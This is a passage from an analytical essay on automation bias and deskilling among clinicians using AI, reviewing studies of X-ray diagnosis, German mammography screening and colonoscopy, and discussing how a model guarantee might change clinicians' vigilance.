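*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* avoids this problem by comparing the same people before and after they saw the AI's opinion on X-rays. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same after a shift, the AI would lower their overall accuracy only if it was wrong in more than about three quarters of cases. Students gained 13.0 points when it was right and lost 9.6 when it was wrong, so their threshold would be about 58%.

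Experts may be less susceptible to automation bias at work. Of 13 studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found the bias. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and similar studies that did find the bias found much weaker evidence of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the bias also seems to vary with the interface and with how accountable people are. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistake when doing so took extra effort. People can also rely on AI too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found over-reliance or a related bias in 10 of 57 studies, but it also found clinicians who dismissed alerts, for whom a guarantee could be an improvement.

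A large study of breast screening has evidence for both sides. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women in Germany. The AI labeled more than half of the scans as normal and alerted radiologists when they had passed a scan it rated highly suspicious. Radiologists with the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. They spent 43% less time on scans labeled normal than on the others. This difference may not reflect carelessness, because such scans may be quicker to read anyway and the study could not time radiologists who worked without the AI.

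The software labeled every woman's scans but showed the labels only to radiologists who chose to use it, which allows a rough comparison. Among women with a "normal" label, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 when at least one of them used the AI and 2.3 when neither did. At the higher rate, radiologists would have found about 16 more cancers in the AI group. But the radiologists with AI recalled slightly more of these women, not fewer, and the comparison rests on only 45 cancers. The AI's warnings led radiologists to find 204 cancers. On these figures, the benefit of the warnings was much larger than any harm from lost vigilance, although a scanner change that made the AI label more cancers as normal could change that.

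Staff could also lose the skill to notice errors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, reviews a Polish study of doctors who used AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. After AI came into routine use, the share of colonoscopies without AI in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A Norwegian trial of 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies did not find such a loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, report that experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss like the Polish one. Sánchez concludes that the evidence that relying on AI impairs performance comes from single studies or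 limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

None of these studies measures v, the change in undeclared harm that a guarantee causes. Measuring it would require an experiment in which all clinicians use the same model, only some learn that it has a guarantee against listed shifts, and all then receive cases with an unlisted shift. No such experiment supports either the rise by half in the invented example or the assumption that v is zero. A hospital could estimate its own v by adding old cases with known model errors to the daily work, with safeguards for patients, and comparing how many of the errors staff catch before and after they hear about the guarantee.
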